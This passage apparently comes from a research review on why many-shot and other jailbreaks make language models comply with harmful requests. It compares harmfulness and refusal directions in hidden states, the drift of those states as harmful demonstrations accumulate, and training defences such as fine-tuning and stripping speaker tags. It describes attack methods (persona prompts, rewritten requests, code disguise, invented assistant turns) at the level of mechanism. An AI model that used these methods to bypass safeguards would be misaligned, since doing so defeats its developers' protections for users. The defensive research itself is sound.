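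The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is itself a word of refusal. The direction may leave the model's judgement unchanged, or it may push the model to say "No" whatever its judgement is. An example in the researchers' conference slides suggests that it does push the model towards "No". For a dangerous request, the model correctly answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If the refusal direction were just a second harmfulness direction, the answer would have stayed "Certainly". It is less certain whether the direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, and neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would test this better.

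*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeats the task on newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and initially reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In a stricter comparison with a random direction of the same length, it reversed none of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore weak for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that jailbreak researchers use most.

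### Jailbroken and fine-tuned models

Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts the same way, by which cluster their hidden states were closer to at each position. The attacks were meaningless strings added to a request, persuasive rewording, and prompt templates. Overall, the refusal scores were on the side of requests the model accepts, but the harmfulness scores remained high for some attacks. On one slide, the claim is broader, that models identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful. The paper's abstract limits this to "certain jailbreak methods", which fits the results better.

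Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, gives a rough idea of how often recognition survives. It classifies a request by whether its hidden state at the last instruction token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It was 75% accurate on persuasion attacks against Qwen2, so about a quarter of those prompts did not register as harmful, which shows that recognition can vary even within one type of attack on one model. The detector also identifies harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake, so a developer could use it to correct both missed attacks and mistaken refusals.

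Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. This reversed the models' behaviour but barely changed their internal representation of harm, and the detector still worked.

This result matters for many-shot jailbreaking because Chen and colleagues argue that harmful demonstrations act like a short round of fine-tuning. If they are right, harm recognition should also remain largely intact after the demonstrations. But they have not shown that the two are equivalent, and unlike fine-tuning, a many-shot prompt also gives the model tens of thousands of tokens of new text to process.

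### Three attacks on one plane

*HARC* plots the harmfulness reading at the last instruction token against the refusal reading at the last prompt token. A plain harmful request is high on both, and a harmless one is low on both. An attack that separates recognition from refusal is high on one and low on the other. The table shows where DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack fell on Llama-3.1-8B, along with the harmfulness reading once the model had started to answer.

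| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Harmfulness during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | High | Low | High |
| PAIR (rewritten request) | Very low | High | High |
| CodeAttack (disguised as code) | Low | Low | Moderate |

PAIR's harmfulness reading was negative at nearly every layer, even lower than the reading for ordinary harmless requests. The researchers suggest that PAIR's rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. Its refusal reading is more puzzling, because the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. A high refusal reading therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal, and PAIR is an exception to the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

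The pattern was less clear on Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN and PAIR both scored moderate to high on the two axes, with DAN closer to plain harmful requests. CodeAttack again looked harmless. Rewriting a request may therefore remove much more of the harm signal in one model than in another.

To measure recognition during the answer, the researchers averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the reply and used them to compute new harmfulness and refusal directions. The harmfulness direction was the difference between harmful and benign answers, and the refusal direction was the difference between refusals and harmful answers. Under DAN and PAIR, both readings rose to about the level of plain harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the model recognizes what it is writing, but too late to change course.

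A simpler explanation is that the answer is easier to judge than the request, because PAIR disguises the request while a harmful answer is openly harmful. The high reading could therefore come from the answer's text, without any change in how the model judges the request. The researchers also took each attack's reading at the token where it peaked, so the results show that recognition returns at some point but not that it lasts through the answer. For many-shot prompts, a high reading during the answer would not show whether the model had recognized the target request as harmful.

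The researchers used these findings to design a training method, also called HARC, which fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions together, in both the prompt and the answer, while harmless ones activate neither. It cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen-2.5-7B, with almost no loss of general ability and no overall rise in mistaken refusals.

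The training helped least against CodeAttack, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. The researchers suggest this is because the training strengthens an existing harm signal, and CodeAttack leaves very little of one. By the same reasoning, coupling the directions would do little against many-shot prompts if the demonstrations erased the model's recognition of harm.

### Lower harm readings and where researchers took them

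*Understanding Jailbreak Success* provides more support for the view that jailbreaks reduce harm recognition. The researchers collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful questions, and analysed the attacks that worked on four chat models. To build the harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with the same structure and most of the same words, so that topic and style would contribute less to the difference between the two sets. In most of the models, the successful jailbreaks had much lower harmfulness readings than the same questions asked plainly.

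But the size of the drop did not predict how well an attack worked. An attack that places the question among poetry-writing tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of questions to Vicuna 13B. An attack on Qwen 14B nearly always succeeded despite a smaller drop. If lost recognition were the main cause of compliance, the attacks that caused the largest drops should generally have succeeded most often. The researchers also did not test whether restoring the signal would bring back refusals.

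Where recognition is measured may explain part of the difference from Zhao and colleagues' results. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* measures it at the tag that closes the user's turn, and Zhao and colleagues associate the last token of this tag with refusal. Some of the apparent loss of recognition could therefore be a loss of refusal. Because concurrent work on refusal had raised this possibility, the paper repeats the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of each question. The drops became smaller in every model except MPT 7B but did not disappear.

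The repeat analysis makes it less likely that the whole drop reflects refusal, but doesn't rule this out, because the harmful questions used to build the direction were still ones the models would normally refuse. Token position also can't explain PAIR's low harmfulness reading on Llama-3.1-8B, because that reading came from the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues found harm recognition. So at least one kind of attack seems to reduce recognition at that position.

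Many jailbreaks add instructions after the harmful request, so the last instruction token, where the user's text ends, belongs to those added instructions. In a many-shot prompt the target request comes last, which makes this position easier to interpret. However, the hidden state there still depends on the hundreds of dialogues before it, and a direction fitted on short prompts may not represent the same concept in such a long context.

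Multi-turn attacks come somewhat closer to that situation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compares harmfulness directions taken from the end of the instruction with refusal-related directions taken from the tokens after it. The harmfulness directions generally gave clearer separation and were more consistent across models and attacks. The separation also tended to improve from early to late turns, especially for Crescendo and another multi-turn attack, ActorAttack.

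A harm signal can therefore persist as a conversation gets longer. But a Crescendo conversation becomes more openly harmful as it goes on, which should strengthen the signal anyway, whereas the dialogues in a many-shot prompt are harmful from the start. The refusal-related directions in this study are also a loose measure of refusal, because they come from comparing successful attacks with failed ones.

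### Objections to a single refusal direction

Studies that measure refusal along one direction may miss part of it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of directions that control refusal. The researchers looked for sets of perpendicular directions where any mixture without negative weights would also control refusal. They tested 256 random mixtures from each set and found sets of up to five directions in every model they examined.

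Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing to help with crimes, declining questions that are too vague to answer, and refusing harmless questions by mistake. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Yet adding almost any of the 11 made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model mentioned safety or the law or said it was not human.

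Removing a direction gave different results. With the direction for core safety refusals removed, the models answered only 2% to 14% of the requests they had previously refused, depending on the model. With a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal removed, they answered 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the safety direction largely suppressed refusals on safety topics, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures unless most of the earlier refusals were of other kinds.

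If refusal has several components, an attack could weaken one and leave another in place. This might be why PAIR succeeded while the measured refusal direction was active. In that case, a many-shot prompt could also weaken refusal without much change along the one direction a researcher measures.

Other objections concern how separate harmfulness and refusal are. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues, and 0.16 in GPT-OSS, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. However, Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, so token position could account for part of the difference.

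*HARC* allows a partial check because it includes harmfulness and refusal directions for both the prompt and the answer. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each concept's direction in the prompt stayed aligned with its direction in the answer, while harmfulness and refusal within the answer had a cosine of 0.27. The directions in this model therefore depend less on position than on concept, although all four were much closer together in a middle layer. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the harmfulness directions in the prompt and the answer had a cosine of 0.31. Harmfulness and refusal within the answer had a cosine of 0.69, so the two concepts are much less distinct there than in Llama's answers.

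A low cosine can also come from the choice of test questions. In an early analysis for *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the researchers found a cosine of about 0.1 and concluded that refusal responds to a feature other than harm. Their test set contained many harmless questions with alarming words, which models often refuse by mistake. They then varied harm and alarming words independently. The model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, and 59% of the harmless requests that contained them, even though these had low harm scores. The mistaken refusals had lowered the cosine, and the researchers dropped their claim.

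The same problem could affect Zhao and colleagues' evidence from harmless requests that models refused. It doesn't affect their evidence from harmful requests that models accepted, which still registered as harmful at the last instruction token. A close link between harm recognition and refusal in ordinary use also doesn't mean that they must fail together.

### Whether the studies included many-shot prompts

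Neither Zhao and colleagues nor *HARC* measured many-shot prompts, although *HARC* cites the attack. The closest case in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* is a prompt with a few examples of harmful questions and answers in a data format, which succeeded on 87% to 99% of questions, depending on the model. This prompt also explicitly asks the model for more such examples, so its success does not depend on the examples alone. The paper leaves the many-shot attack described by Anil and colleagues for future work and notes that it might work through a distinctly different process. Chen and colleagues did measure hidden states while varying the number of demonstrations.

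## What happens inside the model as demonstrations accumulate

Chen and colleagues made the most direct measurement so far by recording the model's hidden state for a fixed harmful request while increasing the number of demonstrations before it. The state moved progressively from the region of harmful prompts to the region of benign ones, and they conclude that the request crosses a boundary between harmful and benign. The same movement would occur if the model lost only its refusal signal, so the result doesn't show that the model stops recognizing harm.

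### The drift from 1 to 16 demonstrations

Chen and colleagues first ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts without demonstrations. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to reduce each prompt's hidden state from several thousand numbers to two. On the resulting plot, harmful prompts fell in one region and benign prompts in another.

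Next they put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the target request and plotted the request's final-token hidden state on the same plane. With 1 demonstration, the points clustered in the harmful region, and the model refused. With 16, they formed a separate cluster entirely on the benign side. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 lay between these two, in order of the number of demonstrations. Both models showed the same pattern.

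The researchers describe this as vector addition, with each demonstration adding a small, consistent displacement. If so, the clusters for 8 and 16 demonstrations should be eight times as far apart as those for 1 and 2. The researchers report the order of the clusters but not the distances between them, so later demonstrations may instead have counted for less than earlier ones, as the discount in the persona study implies.

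Position on the plane also seems to be a poor guide to behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B's cluster was already on the benign side at 16 demonstrations, but at 32 the model still gave no harmful answer to at least 60% of HarmBench requests. The paper gives conflicting figures for this, but all of them are at least that high. Either Qwen answers the plotted request unusually readily, or a request can lie on the benign side without getting a harmful answer. Plotting answered and refused requests separately, at the same number of demonstrations, would show which explanation is right.

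### Whether the request crosses a harm boundary

A chat prompt normally ends with closing symbols added by the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last of these symbols indicate whether the model will refuse, while those at the end of the user's text indicate the harmfulness of the request.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed the difference in 15 models, including Qwen2.5-7B. They used the fact that models disagree about which prompts to refuse. For each pair of models, A and B, they took the prompts that one model refused and the other answered, and calculated

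Π = π_A + π_B − 1

Here π_A is the probability that a harm reading from model A is higher for a prompt that A refused than for one it answered, and π_B is the same for model B. Suppose both models' readings depend only on the content of the prompts and rank them identically. Every prompt that A refused is one that B answered, so if π_A is 0.6, then π_B must be 0.4 and Π is zero. A positive Π means each model's reading follows its own refusals. For comparison, a model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

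The readings were largely independent of each model's decision at the end of the user's text, but they followed it at the last template token, where Mishra and colleagues could not distinguish them from readings along a refusal direction. Any drift measured there is therefore at least partly a drift in refusal.

Chen and colleagues do not specify whether their prompts included the closing symbols. If they left them out, the final token would be the end of the request, which is the better place to look for harm recognition. Even then, the plane could reflect harm, refusal, or both, because they fitted it using PCA on plain harmful and benign prompts, which differ in both respects.

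In a hypothetical example, the hidden state at the final token has one number for harm and one for refusal. Plain harmful prompts have the values (1, 5) and benign prompts have (0, 0). The main axis of variation runs from the benign average to the harmful average, and a prompt's position along it is (harm + 5 × refusal)/√26.

| State of the request | Harm | Refusal | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
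| Harmful, no demonstrations | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Harm recognized, refusal lost | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harm no longer recognized, refusal intact | 0 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Both lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary benign prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the refusal signal is gone, a request that the model still fully recognizes as harmful is at 0.2, close to the benign prompts. Losing recognition alone would barely change its position. The real proportions are unknown, so the example shows only that the observed drift can happen without any loss of recognition.

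The paper's wording is inconsistent on this point. Its description of the experiment refers to a "harm/benign decision boundary", but its conclusion says the request moves away from the "refusal-associated region". The measurement supports the second description better.

### Missing comparisons

Chen and colleagues tracked a harmful request but did not report what happens to a harmless one after the same demonstrations. If a request for a cake recipe moved by the same amount in the same direction, the model would still separate the two requests as clearly as before. They also did not test harmless demonstrations, so some of the drift might come from the longer prompt alone.

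The demonstrations also had a uniform layout. By the final token of the prompt, the model may already represent features of its upcoming reply, including its layout. Most benign prompts lead to a full answer and most harmful ones to a short apology, so when the model is about to answer a harmful prompt in full and in the demonstrated layout, its representation of that prompt could be closer to those of benign prompts because of the form of the reply.

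Two coordinates also leave out most of the hidden state. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained classifiers on final-token hidden states from plain harmful and benign prompts, then tested them on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the templates lowered the detection rate from 95.0% to 72.2%. On average, the missed prompts still differed from ordinary benign ones, but only 3.5% of this difference, measured by squared length, lay in the part of the hidden state that the classifier used. Prompts on the benign side of a two-dimensional plane could likewise differ from benign prompts in ways the plane doesn't show.

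Doda also applied the classifier to earlier tokens. Token matching could find the original request in 87 of the wrapped prompts that the classifier had missed on Llama, and the classifier flagged the request's own tokens in all 87. That suggests the model represented the harm at the request's tokens, even though the classifier could no longer detect it at the final token. However, the classifier also gave a high score somewhere in every harmless test prompt, which weakens this evidence. In a many-shot prompt, it would probably flag the demonstrations too, and those detections would not show whether the model recognized the harm in the target request.

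Results for Crescendo show that a model's hidden states can move towards the benign region at one position while the harm signal is clear at another. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* cites an earlier study in which Llama-3-8B's hidden states for its own replies moved towards the benign region as turns accumulated, much like the drift under many-shot prompts. The newer study, which covered both of the models that Chen and colleagues used, measured at the end of the user's message and found a harm signal that generally became clearer over the turns.

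### What the comparison with fine-tuning predicts

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the demonstrations to a short round of fine-tuning. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, harm recognition largely survived real fine-tuning. If the comparison holds, the drift at the final token would reflect a loss of refusal.

The comparison with fine-tuning gives reason to expect that the model still recognizes the harm, so it fits poorly with the claim that the request crosses a harm boundary and the model stops recognizing it as harmful.

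The prediction could still be wrong because demonstrations, unlike fine-tuning, change the text the model reads before the request. Attention carries information from that text into the hidden state at the end of the request, so demonstrations could lower the harm reading in a way that fine-tuning cannot.

Researchers could test the prediction by fine-tuning a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the same demonstrations and comparing its harm and refusal signals with those of the original model under attack, at the end of the request and at the last template token. If both models lost the refusal signal but only the attacked one lost the harm signal, the attack would affect harm recognition differently from fine-tuning.

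A related attack also uses invented assistant text but puts it after the request, as the start of the model's answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, this cut refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. The harm reading at the end of the prompt stayed exactly the same because the model computes it before reaching the invented text. Many-shot demonstrations come before the request, so they can change this reading.

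### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A harm reading could mislead in a long prompt even if it is taken from the right position. Lampinen and colleagues found that the readings for "factuality" and "ethics" reversed in their opposite-day experiment, which used a prompt that also contained invented assistant replies.

They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model both possible answers in turn, took a reading at the answer token, and calculated a margin:

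margin = Σ (reading for the true answer − reading for the false answer)

A positive margin means that true answers lie further towards the "factual" end of the direction than false ones. With no other text in the prompt, the margin was clearly positive. It shrank considerably after the opposite-day instruction and became negative after two example questions with reversed answers, meaning that false answers now lay further towards the "factual" end. The margin for the "ethics" direction also became negative. The model's behaviour changed in the same way, and its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

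Lampinen and colleagues tested their second factuality direction, the one fitted to withstand opposite day, on two long conversations. In one, the assistant discussed its own consciousness, and in the other it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

The readings reversed only for questions on the topic of the conversation, and the model's answers followed the same pattern. After the chakras conversation, the model's accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, but it still answered 95.0% of the general questions correctly.

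In a many-shot prompt, the target request resembles the demonstrations that fill the conversation, so its harm reading may reverse. An ethics question unrelated to the demonstrations might keep its normal reading. This is an extrapolation from results on factuality, since the researchers did not fit a more robust version of the "ethics" direction.

### Text as behaviour to continue

Who appears to be speaking seems to matter more than what the prompt contains. Lampinen and colleagues also tested conversations in which the assistant wrote a science-fiction story at the user's request. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed them more, but still much less than the conversation in which the assistant discussed its own consciousness.

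Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found a similar contrast in behaviour. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice about finance or extreme sports, presented either as demonstrations (the assistant's own earlier answers) or as documents to consult, and then asked unrelated questions. The model gave bad answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often after the demonstrations than after the documents, when it gave them less than 1% of the time. The question-and-answer layout had no effect when labels marked the same advice as negative examples.

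Both results favour the explanation based on roles. A model that simply became accustomed to harmful or false material should respond similarly to stories, documents and dialogues. However, Liu and colleagues found a smaller difference between formats in Grok 4.1 and none in several other models. Their questions were also mostly harmless, so they did not test whether a model still recognizes a harmful request.

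Model size may matter too. The reversals in the long conversations were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. The two models in the drift experiment have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they might show smaller reversals than the largest Gemma. Gemma's results may not carry over to other model families, though Qwen3-14B also showed the opposite-day reversal.

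### A changed role or a changed meaning

A lower harm reading at the end of the target request in a many-shot prompt could occur because the model has changed roles rather than lost the ability to recognize harm. In the scripted debate from Lampinen and colleagues, the readings reversed every time the speaker changed, which would be unlikely if the model had lost the knowledge.

The direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in short prompts may also change meaning and measure something else after a hundred dialogues. The same reading could then have a different cause in a long prompt than in a short one.

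Steering experiments provide some evidence that this happens. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction in the model's activations just before the answer. With no conversation in the prompt, adding this direction pushed the model towards answering "yes". After the chakras conversation, it pushed the model towards "no" on questions about chakras, but in the conversation about consciousness it kept its original effect. Because a direction's effect can depend on the conversation, researchers would have to check it in many-shot prompts specifically.

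Harmfulness directions may also need to be fitted on conversations similar to the ones they are used on. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, directions fitted on the last turn of multi-turn conversations separated harmful from benign ones best. Directions fitted on single requests, or on requests after harmless filler, were less consistent across the model's layers. The last-turn directions had an advantage, though, because they could reflect differences between whole conversations as well as between final requests.

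Lampinen and colleagues tried to reverse the change by adding an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user says that the assistant has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the assistant criticizes them. The factuality readings moved substantially back towards the correct side but did not recover fully. This fits a change of role, since the assistant had become a critic, but the criticism also gave the model new information by pointing out misleading claims.

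### Early and late layers

Earlier research on false demonstrations suggested that a model can process a question normally and still give the answer its examples call for. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) compared prompts containing correct examples with prompts containing incorrect ones. They decoded a prediction from each intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there, to see how the model's answer developed.

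In the early layers, correct and incorrect examples led to similar predictions. The predictions diverged sharply at what the researchers call a "critical layer". After that, accuracy on prompts with incorrect examples fell layer by layer, so the correct answer was easier to recover from the middle of the model than from its final output. They call this decline "overthinking".

They traced part of the effect to "false induction heads", attention heads in late layers that copy false information from the examples. Disabling these heads reduced the fall in accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a reading from hidden states because it comes from changing the model and observing the result. Dai and Patel cite the work as a sign that models do more than superficially follow harmful examples.

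If many-shot jailbreaking works in the same way, the middle layers would process the target request much as they do without demonstrations, and the late layers would override the result. The middle layers would then still predict the model's normal reply, which for a harmful request is a refusal. Finding that prediction would show that the late layers override the refusal, but it would be only indirect evidence that the model recognizes the harm.

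The choice of layer also matters for the drift experiment, and Chen and colleagues do not say which layer they used. According to *HARC*, the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most similar around layer 12 and differ most in layers 20 to 28. A measurement around layer 12 could hardly separate harmfulness from refusal. A measurement from a late layer could, but only if the researchers measured each along its own direction.

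### The missing measurement

No study appears to have measured harmfulness at the last instruction token of a many-shot prompt, or asked a model given such a prompt whether the target request is harmful. The multi-turn study comes closest, but its attacks do not fill the prompt with examples of compliance. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* uses demonstrations and estimates how risky each prompt is, but a separate detector makes that estimate, so the estimate doesn't show what the attacked model recognizes.

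A useful experiment would compare a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic under three conditions: with no demonstrations, after harmful demonstrations, and after harmless demonstrations of the same length. Suppose the harm readings are 5 for the harmful request and 1 for the harmless one without demonstrations, and 2 and −2 after 100 harmful demonstrations. Both readings drop by 3, but the gap is still 4, so the model separates the two requests as well as before. Readings of 1 and 1 would be much better evidence that it no longer recognizes the harm.

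If the gap disappeared, researchers could fit a new direction on requests that follow many demonstrations. If the new direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, the information about harm would still be present, and the old direction would have changed its meaning. This wouldn't prove that the model uses the information, since a classifier can detect harm from vocabulary alone. Mishra and colleagues found that, on reworded requests, a classifier based only on words and word pairs ranked harm better than Latent Guard in all 15 models. They also cite an argument that averages taken at the end of a request can reflect its wording.

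Researchers could avoid the problem of fitting a direction by asking the model for its judgement, both during the dialogue and after an exchange that ends the role. But the question itself could change the role, a limitation Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiments.

The experiment should cover more than one trained copy of a model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and compared how often each jailbreak prompt worked on them. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run but saw the safety examples in a different order, and at 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues studied behaviour, not hidden states, but if models from separate pretraining runs also represent harm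 differently, a result from one released version of Llama may not hold for another run with the same data and safety training.

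## What training against the attack changes

A developer can include many-shot prompts in a model's safety training and reward the model for refusing at the end of them. This may raise C in the power law, which makes a harmful reply less likely from the start, or lower the exponent α, which makes added demonstrations less effective. The difference matters most in long prompts because they contain more demonstrations.

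### Delaying the attack or stopping its growth

If the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply after n demonstrations is Cn^(−α), with no floor, then lowering it to a threshold s takes (C/s)^(1/α) demonstrations. Multiplying C by r therefore multiplies the required number by r^(1/α). With α = 0.5, a model with sixteen times the original C withstands 256 times as many demonstrations. By April 2024, some context windows had already grown by nearly the same factor, to about 250 times the size typical at the start of 2023.

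If α falls to zero instead, the score no longer depends on the number of demonstrations, so a model that refuses after one demonstration also refuses after ten thousand.

Raising C is still useful, especially when α is already small. With α = 0.1, a 20% increase in C multiplies the required number of demonstrations by about six. Anil and colleagues accept that this might protect a model with a limited context window. But they also found that combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower C again, which reduces the required number of demonstrations just as sharply.

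### Early experiments on Claude

Anil and colleagues first tested whether more of the usual safety training would help by measuring the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised C but did not lower α.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in its most likely replies, which lowers the probability of every other reply, harmful or not. To test whether this explained the rise in C, the researchers recalculated the scores with the model's probabilities spread more evenly. Even the best setting undid only a small part of the rise.

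They then trained on the attack itself, using prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations. The demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the target request could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations, but the final reply was always benign. The target request was harmless in four of the eight combinations, so a model could not do well by refusing whenever the prompt contained harmful dialogues.

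The researchers tested the supervised version with up to 30 demonstrations. After training on roughly a billion tokens, C was higher and α was largely unchanged. Benign demonstrations no longer made a benign answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave such answers, but harmful demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely at about the same rate as before.

Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave the same result. Many-shot prompts with up to 10 demonstrations replaced the usual harmful requests, and a second model penalized harmful replies. The floor K did not move noticeably in any of these experiments, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training prompts. Anil and colleagues did not rule out that a different kind of training might work better.

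### Training Llama to recover

Ackerman and Panickssery reported a better result with Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, some of which were attacks containing 8 to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers, or 8 to 65 of insults. Each attack ended with a reply that refused the harmful request or answered the innocent question politely. In these attacks, they trained the model to produce only the final reply, not the demonstrations before it. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational ability and in-context learning.

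The researchers combined this training with a second defence, which they call input sanitization. A company that hosts a model can remove the control tokens that mark speakers from any text a user submits. An attacker then can't insert genuine assistant turns, but can still write a dialogue with improvised labels inside a single user message. The researchers simulated this kind of attack by replacing the standard tags with random labels. They also used such labels in half of the attack examples in training.

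They tested the model on four datasets. Held-out examples from Harmful1 and Insults resembled the training data, while Harmful2 and Harmful3 came from sources not used in training. The table shows how the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood per token changed as demonstrations were added. Judging by the starting and final values, each slope appears to be the change per doubling of the number of demonstrations. A negative slope means the harmful reply became more likely.

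| Defence | Harmful1 | Harmful2 | Harmful3 | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag stripping | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.011 | +0.010 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Both | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

The margins of error are 0.001 or 0.002. On the three harmful datasets, the undefended model's slope was significantly steeper than the slope with stripped tags. Fine-tuning brought the slope to zero or above on every dataset except Harmful1, where the harmful reply still became more likely with each doubling. This is surprising because Harmful1 supplied the harmful requests for the training.

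The change in the model's answers was much clearer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged its replies to 100 target requests per dataset. Each request followed 48 demonstrations, or 28 for Harmful3. The table gives the share of replies judged inappropriate, with a range where the judges differed.

| Dataset | No defence | Tag stripping | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
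| Harmful2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

The fine-tuned model behaved about as well after the longest attacks as with no demonstrations. Tag stripping alone stopped nearly all harmful answers but fewer than half of the insults, so fine-tuning made the greater difference for insults.

The remaining slope on Harmful1 suggests that a longer attack could succeed. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks begin on this dataset when the negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1, which is 0 on the logarithmic scale. The fine-tuned model was at 0.03 on that scale after 48 demonstrations. If it kept falling by 0.011 with each doubling of the number of demonstrations, it would reach 0 at about 320. The margin of error in the slope alone gives a range of about 240 to 480, and the threshold is itself a rough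 interpolation. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that roughly 256 demonstrations would be needed, taking about 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Chen and colleagues later ran the same model with 256 demonstrations, so a direct test is possible.

### Side effects of the training

Training against the attack did not stop the model from learning from examples in general. In one test, each example paired a string of sixteen ones and zeros with the matching "odd" and "even" labels, without any instructions. The fine-tuned model learned this task as well as the original model did.

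Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the models on 200 harmful requests from OR-Bench and 200 harmless ones that look harmful. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and no fewer of the harmful ones. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, it scored 7.73 out of 10 and the original 7.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

The main drawback was a change of style in long, harmless conversations. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists, which the researchers think more varied training data would correct. When the judges compared replies side by side, they preferred the original model's by more than two to one, but they rated the two models' replies about equally acceptable when they saw them individually.

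Ackerman and Panickssery also tried marking every token with a vector that indicates who wrote it, so that the model could distinguish itself from the invented assistant. This never reliably beat fine-tuning alone. Another variant, which also trained the model to predict some of the invented assistant's harmful replies, flattened the slopes very effectively. They abandoned it because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour.

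### Why the two studies disagree about the exponent

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the training examples with improvised labels. They write that without those examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Variation in the labels may have kept the model from associating recovery with one layout.

Prompt length could also explain why the Claude and Llama results differ, but the Claude results count against this. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested the supervised version on up to 30, whereas the Llama tests never exceeded the lengths used in training. A model may resist the attack at the lengths it was trained on and still fail at longer ones. But if training had worked at the shorter lengths, which the Claude tests also included, the line should have been flat up to 10 demonstrations and steeper afterwards.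 Anil and colleagues instead describe an exponent that hardly changed.

Ackerman and Panickssery doubt that the slope would turn downwards in longer prompts, because the Claude study found that the slope didn't change up to hundreds of demonstrations. This is weak support, since the longest attacks in the Claude study were on models without this kind of training.

Anil and colleagues scored each reply by its total negative log-likelihood, while Ackerman and Panickssery used the average per token. For replies of the same length, this difference shifts the line up or down but doesn't change its slope.

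The treatment of the floor matters more. Anil and colleagues estimated the floor, K, separately, but Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line, so a higher floor would have looked like a flatter slope. Suppose demonstrations lower a score from 1.2 to 1.0, a drop of 17%. If training adds 1 to both values, the score still falls by 0.2, from 2.2 to 2.0, but this is a drop of only 9%, and the line on a logarithmic scale is about half as steep. This could account for some of the flattening, but not for the positive slopes, because adding a constant cannot make a falling line rise.

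The models also differ in size. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from demonstrations, so the exponent may be easier to reduce in an 8-billion-parameter model. Nobody seems to have applied the Llama recipe to a large model and then tested that model with hundreds of demonstrations.

### Why tag stripping worked better on Llama

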